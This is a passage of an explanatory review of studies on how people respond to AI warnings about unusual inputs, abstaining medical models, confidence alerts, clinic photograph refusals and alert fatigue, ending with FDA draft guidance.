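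Warned participants gave estimates further below the model's than unwarned participants did, with t = −4.72 for the larger odd apartment and t = −5.00 for the smaller one. The t value is the difference between two group averages divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance. Among unwarned participants, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the bad predictions than those who didn't (t = −3.65 and −3.51). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not detect this difference among warned participants (t = −0.004 and −1.64).

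With groups of this size, the warning's t values correspond to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. If the estimates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen warned participant would give a lower price than a randomly chosen unwarned one about 60% of the time. In the first experiment, participants' distances from the model's prediction for the larger odd apartment had a standard deviation of about $196,000. If the spread was similar in the fourth, the warning lowered the average estimate by roughly $65,000, or 4% of the model's prediction. That is modest compared with the $541,000 by which the model overpriced the real two-bathroom apartment, although unwarned participants may already have corrected for part of the error.

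The harm from seeing the formula was about as large as the benefit from the warning. On the smaller apartment, the warning may have reduced that harm without eliminating it, since the difference among warned participants was still nearly half as large as the difference among unwarned participants.

### Why seeing the formula made people miss the problem

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom were less likely than people who could not to notice that it had overpriced an apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, found the same.

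Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The formula may have overloaded people with numbers, so that they overlooked the odd layout. Participants in these experiments had also guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed more accurately, which may have anchored them to a price that was too high. The fourth experiment left out the guessing and the harm remained, so anchoring to the guess can't be the whole explanation. The warning's effect fits the overload explanation, because the red text pointed out the detail people were missing.

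The third experiment suggests a remedy that needs no detector. Participants estimated every price before learning there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that asking people for their own prediction first could make them look at each case more closely, but they didn't compare this with the usual order within a single experiment.

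### What this warning had in its favour

Laypeople can reason about the feature named in the warning. Most people know that a third bathroom adds little to an apartment for one or two people, so they could work out that the price was too high without being told. A warning that a skin photograph has unusual features would not help a patient judge whether the diagnosis is wrong or what the right one might be.

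Participants' own judgment was also better than the model's on an unusual apartment. In the first experiment, people without the model estimated the price of the real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people with it. The model clearly helped on ordinary apartments, where participants would on average have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions instead of adjusting them.

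The researchers also placed the warnings perfectly without a detector, because they knew the formula's weakness, designed the odd apartments to exploit it and wrote the message themselves. The six ordinary apartments in the test got no warning, although the model was wrong by between $20,000 and $292,000 on them. The largest of these errors was on the apartment shown between the two odd ones.

The experiment compared a single message with no message, so it can't separate the effect of naming the unusual feature from the effects of the red text or the request to take the feature into account. Some participants may simply have followed that request. A third group, shown "This apartment is unusual" without saying why, would have helped isolate the effect of giving a reason.

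Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect outliers and alert users. For data in a table, the alert could also name the unusual features. Suppose the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms have a correlation of 0.7, and a listing is one standard deviation below average in bedrooms and two above in bathrooms. Its squared Mahalanobis distance on these two features is 15.3. A listing one standard deviation above average in bedrooms and two above in bathrooms has a squared distance of only 4.3, because large apartments usually have more of both. Since the high score can be traced to this pair of features, the alert can name them. The features inside an image classifier have no names, so a developer would have to find another way to explain the alert.

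### The missing apartment

The model badly overpriced both apartments that had a warning. The experiment included no unusual apartment that the model priced correctly, so it can't show whether the warning also makes people rely less on good predictions.

To measure this needless distrust, researchers would need real apartments, since an invented one has no sale price to compare with the estimates. They could use an apartment unusually far from the subway that still sold for about what the model predicted. Half of the participants would see it with a warning about the distance and half without. If the warned half's estimates were further from the sale price, the difference would be the error added by the warning. Detecting a shift half as large as the one on the overpriced apartments would take more than 500 people in each half.

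Suppose that people follow a correct prediction when they get no warning, and that a warning lowers their estimates by $65,000 whether or not the model is right. The warning then does as much harm when the model prices an apartment correctly as it does good when the model overprices one, so it helps on average only if the model overprices more than half of the flagged apartments. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 inputs, four in five flagged answers were right. People may well adjust less when the price looks sensible to them, but the missing apartment was needed to test this.

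Participants also saw only two warnings, and both were justified. A buyer who browses hundreds of listings and gets a warning on every converted loft might stop reading the warnings.

### When people do no better than the model

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared people with models on familiar and unfamiliar cases. None of the participants got a warning, but the results show what people would have to rely on if they did.

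One task was to predict whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release, and another was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third was to pick someone's profession from five options after reading a short online biography. Liu, Lai and Tan trained the models for the first two tasks on defendants above an age cutoff of 25 or 26 and treated younger ones as unfamiliar. For the third they trained on biographies of at least 281 characters and treated shorter ones as unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 online participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of the model and of people who had no help from it:

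| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models did worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, so flagging those cases would have been justified. The drops are probably larger than usual, because Liu, Lai and Tan chose the cutoffs to make them large. But a user who ignored the model on flagged cases would have lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on professions. On the two tasks about defendants, ignoring the model would hardly have mattered, since people and models were both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

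Other participants had help from the model, such as its predictions with the important features highlighted. On familiar cases, they were less accurate than the model alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was generally smaller, but no form of help made people significantly more accurate than the model.

Liu, Lai and Tan also checked whether people rely less on a model when a case is unfamiliar. In the two tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the task about release terms, they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions, which Liu, Lai and Tan take as a sign that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on such cases. This reading is doubtful, because agreement in that task also dropped among participants who never saw the model's predictions. At least part of the drop must come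 from people's judgments of young defendants differing from the model's predictions, which can happen without people realizing that the model is less reliable on these cases.

In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar biographies. Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that the short texts left people unsure, so people turned to the model. If so, they relied on it more when it was less accurate.

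### General warnings and warnings about one case

A developer could instead give users a general warning, which doesn't require a detector. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments in a medical setting that telling people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to pick up those biases themselves. Chiang and Yin studied people's reliance on models under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) and the effects of teaching laypeople about machine learning in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). Giving users the model's overall accuracy is less promising because, as *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out, accuracy measured on one dataset becomes unreliable when the inputs come from somewhere else.

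General advice also leaves people to work out which cases it applies to, and they seem to be bad at this. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues found that people adjust a model's predictions by similar amounts whether or not the input is unusual. Suppose a model's predictions are 10 too high on ordinary inputs and 50 too high on unusual ones. Someone who subtracts 30 every time is off by 20 on both. In the first experiment, participants who faced both ordinary and unusual inputs ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who faced only one kind.

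The second experiment added a warning when an input's values were outliers, which cut this distance by an average of 35%. An "endorsement", a message shown when the values were typical of the training data, cut it by 28%, and the two together cut it by 49%. If the combined reduction applied to the figures from the first experiment, people facing a mixture would still be about 24% to 41% further off than people facing one kind. The messages were also effective in a third experiment, which included inputs only just outside the range of the training data.

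This is better evidence than the apartment study that warnings can help people tell when to trust a model, because it also measures their adjustments on ordinary inputs. However, the endorsement carries a risk because it reassures the user when the detector misses an unfamiliar input, as a high familiarity score does in the health apps.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), Harris, Capiola and colleagues reported a less encouraging result from an experiment with pictures. They asked 130 online workers to correct a model that labelled animals as cats or dogs. Each round showed 15 pictures for 18 seconds, with yellow borders, meant to signal low confidence, around the five that the model had labelled wrongly. Those five were cats and dogs for one group and animals the model had never learned, such as squirrels, for the other.

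Harris and colleagues expected the second group to do better because a low-confidence flag on a squirrel is easy to make sense of. Participants in that group reported a better understanding of how the model worked and responded faster, but they corrected fewer of its errors and were no more willing to rely on it. Participants in both groups lost $0.25 of their bonus for each picture left with the wrong label. They lost $1.70 on average, which implies about seven such pictures per person, even though the borders marked every error the model made and nothing else.

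## Clinicians told that an image is unusual or that the system will not answer

Clinicians should benefit more from a warning than patients or online workers do, because they can diagnose the case themselves. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of a system that looks for pneumonia in chest x-rays. One alert indicated that an x-ray differed from the model's training data. All four non-radiologists wanted this alert in a future system, but only one radiologist did.

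### Eight physicians and an unusual x-ray

Radensky and colleagues picked the x-rays for this alert by hand, without using a detector. They chose images that looked like children's x-rays, which a model trained on adults may misread. The images came from the model's training dataset, so the alert was part of the mock-up and didn't accurately describe them.

Each physician thought aloud while reading 26 x-rays, each with the model's answer and confidence beside it. Four looked like children's x-rays, and the model's displayed answer for all four was "no pneumonia". Two of the four carried the alert, a short phrase with a red box. A longer version added two typical training images, which most of the physicians found unhelpful.

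Four of the eight said that the alert led them to disregard the model, as it is meant to. But the model was wrong about only one of the two x-rays that carried the alert, so anyone who disregarded the model both times would have rejected a correct answer.

One physician complained that an AI making excuses for itself was "more of a nuisance than anything". Another thought the displayed confidence already gave enough information, and a third had to read the alert several times to understand it. The three participants who knew most about AI liked the alert best. One of them explained that the model's training data included few children, so its answer deserved less confidence. To draw that conclusion, a user has to know that a model's reliability depends on its training data.

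Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. Radiologists can also presumably see that an x-ray shows a child, so the alert gives them less new information.

The researchers asked six of the physicians whether they wanted an answer when the model was less reliable. Two didn't, and the other four did in at least some situations.

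These findings describe what eight people preferred after a session in which alerts appeared far more often than they would in a hospital, and they don't show whether the alert improves diagnoses.

### Confidence alerts for 33 radiologists

Radensky and colleagues measured accuracy in a follow-up study, but only for alerts about very high or very low confidence. They chose these alerts because the radiologists had liked them best and the others seemed to need a lot of redesign. They did not test whether the unusual-input alert improves accuracy.

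In the follow-up, 33 radiologists each read nine x-rays with the alerts and nine without. They rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, saw the model's answer, then rated their suspicion again. The study measured how far the second rating moved towards the correct answer. The alerts made no detectable difference, whether the model was right or wrong and whether its confidence was high or low. The radiologists were also not significantly keener to use the version with alerts.

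This is only weak evidence against such alerts, because the test gave them little chance to help. The model's confidence was extreme on only four of each nine x-rays, one for each combination of high or low confidence and right or wrong answer. The researchers kept only x-rays on which five radiologists agreed, and these were probably easy. On average, participants were right about seven of the eight x-rays with extreme model confidence before they saw the model's answer.

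The statistical test also excludes any radiologist whose rating moved by the same amount with and without the alert. The reported test values imply that fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists remained in each comparison. An alert labelling the confidence as low or high also added very little, because the screen already showed the figure, such as 51% or 99%.

Radensky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Suresh and colleagues gave people information about a model's training data. When the image was abnormal, the information didn't make people more accurate, although they were less likely to follow the model's wrong recommendations, which helps only if they can then find the right answer.

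### "The model defers to you"

A system that abstains withholds its answer, so clinicians cannot follow a wrong one. Researchers often estimate the benefit by simulation. They collect the decisions that clinicians and a model make separately on the same cases, then use the clinician's decision wherever the system would have abstained. This assumes that clinicians who know the system is withholding an answer decide just as they would without the system.

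In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have several of these or none.

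The cases came from 45 real patients. For each one, the clinicians read the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest x-ray, and rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. A rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. They then chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD.

A model trained on similar data made three predictions per patient, or 135 in all, and 75% of them were right. Jabbour and colleagues hand-picked 28 predictions on which the model was nearly always wrong, with an average accuracy of 10%. The system could withhold only these 28 and always showed the other 107, which had an average accuracy of 91%.

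Each clinician went through the study in the same order:

1. They assessed three patients without AI.
2. They read an introduction to the tool. Those who would see withheld predictions also had to answer a question correctly, confirming that a deferral meant the tool might or might not think the patient had the condition.
3. They assessed six patients with AI, three of whom had at least one of the bad predictions. By random assignment, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of each bad one, next to the remaining predictions for the same patient.

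The table covers only the conditions with bad predictions:

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosis missed, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis made, among patients without the condition | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment given, among patients without the condition | 38% | 53% | 40% |

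Withholding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy nearly back to its level without AI. Treatment accuracy regained less than half of what it had lost, although the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

The type of error also changed. Clinicians who saw the message missed 46% of the diagnoses, compared with 39% when they had no AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues did find a statistically significant increase in missed treatments, of 35% relative to having no AI.

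Clinicians who saw the message still used the remaining predictions. For the conditions with good predictions, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw every prediction and 86% in the group that had some withheld.

Bad predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy most among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who train for less time than physicians. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw the bad predictions, and was 66% when the system withheld them. For physicians, the figures were 65%, 59% and 63%. The study was too small to test these group differences, but they suggest that abstention is most helpful to clinicians who rely most on the model.

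### Why clinicians missed more

A short calculation shows what kind of change the message may have caused. Suppose that each patient raises some level of suspicion in the clinician, who makes the diagnosis when the suspicion passes a cutoff. Suppose also that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the condition. The error rates in the table then imply how far apart the two curves are:

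| | Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Cutoff, measured from the average patient without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Bad predictions shown | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Bad predictions withheld | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The bad predictions made clinicians much worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Withholding them restored that ability completely, but the clinicians wanted more evidence before making a diagnosis. Compared with working without AI, they would miss a condition in seven more of every 100 patients who have it and wrongly diagnose it in six fewer of every 100 who don't.

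The treatment results look worse than that. Clinicians missed more of the treatments patients needed, but gave unnecessary treatments about as often as without AI (40% against 38%). More caution would at least have reduced unnecessary treatments.

Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Clinicians may read the deferral as a hint that the patient doesn't have the condition. The question before the AI cases was meant to prevent this, but the researchers can't be certain that everyone fully understood.
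- The predictions on the screen come to mind more easily, so clinicians may blame the illness on one of those conditions and neglect the one without a prediction. Psychologists call this availability bias.
- The message may make the case seem harder and push clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

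The first two explanations fit the diagnostic results better. Both predict fewer diagnoses of the withheld condition, whether or not the patient has it, as the table shows. If slower thinking caused more errors, wrong diagnoses should have become more common too, but they fell from 27% to 21%.

The experiment can't separate the first two explanations. Adding a group that sees three deferrals and no predictions for some patients could help do so. Without predictions, availability bias could not cause missed diagnoses, but clinicians who take a deferral as a "no" would still miss them. If availability bias is the main cause, a skin app that gives a single diagnosis would not have this problem. An earlier study by Bondi and colleagues, in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs, used a system that either gave one answer or deferred, and found that deferral reduced the harm from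 wrong predictions.

The three cases without AI always came first, which is a weakness in the design because practice or tiredness could account for part of any difference from that baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between 56% and 64%, because those figures come from two randomly assigned groups at the same stage of the study.

### What a hand-picked selection leaves out

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by hand, so that they could study the effect of abstention separately from the quality of the detector that triggers it. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real detector would also withhold many correct predictions. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 inputs, four in five of the flagged answers were right.

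The study's figures give a rough idea of how withholding flagged predictions would affect accuracy. If such a detector flags 100 predictions, 80 good and 20 bad, and the system shows them all, clinicians get 85% of the cases with good predictions right and 56% of those with bad ones, which makes about 79 correct diagnoses. If the system withholds them all, and clinicians who lose a good prediction do as well as they would without AI, they get 80% and 64% right, or about 77 correct diagnoses. Withholding would then make clinicians slightly less accurate. It would help only if more than about 38% of the withheld predictions were bad.

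Some of the detectors in the earlier calculation would pass this test, such as one whose classifier gets every unfamiliar input wrong, so that 44% of flagged answers are errors. But the estimate favors abstention, because it assumes that a needless deferral does no harm beyond losing the prediction. Clinicians who take "the model defers to you" as a hint that the patient is well may do worse than they would without AI, including on cases where the withheld prediction was correct.

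A real detector would also miss some bad predictions. In the study, nearly all the predictions that clinicians in the abstaining group saw were good, so trusting them was sensible. Clinicians who know that a system withholds its doubtful answers may trust the remaining ones more, as users of the health apps did when familiarity scores were high. A bad prediction that the detector missed could then do more harm than it would in a system that never abstains, an effect the experiment could not measure.

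### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

In an online study, a refusal has no consequences for the patient. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand who were using a Google system on real patients. The system checks photographs of the eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses take the photographs, which they had previously sent to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give one in less than ten minutes.

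The system also rejected photographs that fell below a quality threshold, which were more than a fifth of the total according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the model was trained on high-quality scans.

If the system refused a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who couldn't easily take time off work or didn't have a car. The nurses were frustrated, particularly when they saw no sign of disease in the picture and thought the appointment unnecessary. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs so that the system would accept them.

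Poor image quality is a different trigger from unfamiliarity. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede's (2020) own account of the project, explains that blurs and dark areas might hide parts of the eye that the system needs to see. A quality check looks for such defects, while a novelty detector compares the image with the training data. Both can flag a dim photograph, because it is also unlike the sharp scans in the training set. However, a clear photograph of an eye disease that the model has no label for would pass the quality check but be flagged by the novelty detector.

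Both triggers interrupt the nurse in the same way. The system gives no result, the patient is waiting, and someone has to decide what happens next. The Thai clinics therefore give an idea of how disruptive a novelty detector would be if it abstained as often.

The usual 5% false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how often a system will interrupt people. Developers set the threshold for that rate using pictures similar to the training data. In a dim clinic, most pictures may differ from those, and the share that the system refuses can be several times higher than 5%. Refusals also take up the specialists' time that the system is meant to save. In Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, each refused photograph sent another patient to a specialist.

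In response, the researchers had eye specialists review the refused photographs alongside the patient's medical records and then decide whether the patient needed to travel. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety. The change didn't require a better detector, but it depended on specialists with time to look at the photographs, which an app for home users may not have.

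A system can match specialists at diagnosis and still create extra work for a clinic when it refuses to answer. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a partly Google-funded trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The deep-learning system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same images detected 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false positives. In total, 31.5% of patients got a referral, for reasons that included ungradable photographs as well as eye disease and poor vision.

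### One more alert among many

A novelty warning in a hospital would compete with the alerts clinicians already get. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City responded to more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The reminders suggested care such as vaccinations or diabetes tests, and the drug alerts warned about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

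The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five.

About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. A novelty detector could easily produce such repeats, because a patient with an implant or unusual anatomy would probably set it off at every scan.

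Alert fatigue may arise because people stop noticing an alert they have seen often, or because too many uninformative alerts make the useful ones hard to pick out. Ancker and colleagues compared these two explanations. They followed six newly introduced reminders and found no general decline in acceptance over time. Acceptance clearly dropped only for a flu-vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The total number of patients or visits made no difference either. These findings favour the second explanation, so raising fewer false alarms is likely to help more than redesigning a warning to look fresh.

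The study compared clinicians who received different numbers of alerts, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. For example, clinicians with more complicated patients get more reminders, though the 30% figure is already adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had. Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision, since the clinician often knows something that isn't in the record. The exact percentages may not apply to novelty warnings, because a vaccine reminder is meant to prompt an action, while a novelty warning is meant to make the clinician doubt an answer on the screen.

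Clinicians may be less likely to dismiss a novelty warning than some other alerts because it can appear when it is relevant. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. A warning about a model's answer can appear while the clinician is reading that answer. But one participant in the same study reported no fatigue from poor alerts because staff had stopped relying on them, so a lack of complaints about a warning doesn't show that anyone is using it.

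### Regulatory expectations

The closest thing to an official American position is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025. It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to market a device that uses AI. In July 2026 the FDA still labelled it a draft that was "not for implementation" and contained only non-binding recommendations, so it can't require manufacturers to warn users about inputs outside a model's scope or to make the device abstain on them.

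The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its device guidance plan, below its top priorities. The same list includes final guidance on the human-factors information that manufacturers submit about how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it.

The FDA's draft has an appendix on evaluating usability and an example of a model card, a short document that describes a model for its users. A usability evaluation would be a good way to test whether clinicians take "the model defers to you" as a diagnosis. A model card can list the patients for whom a model is unsuitable, but it can't alert a nurse when the photograph on the screen shows one of them.
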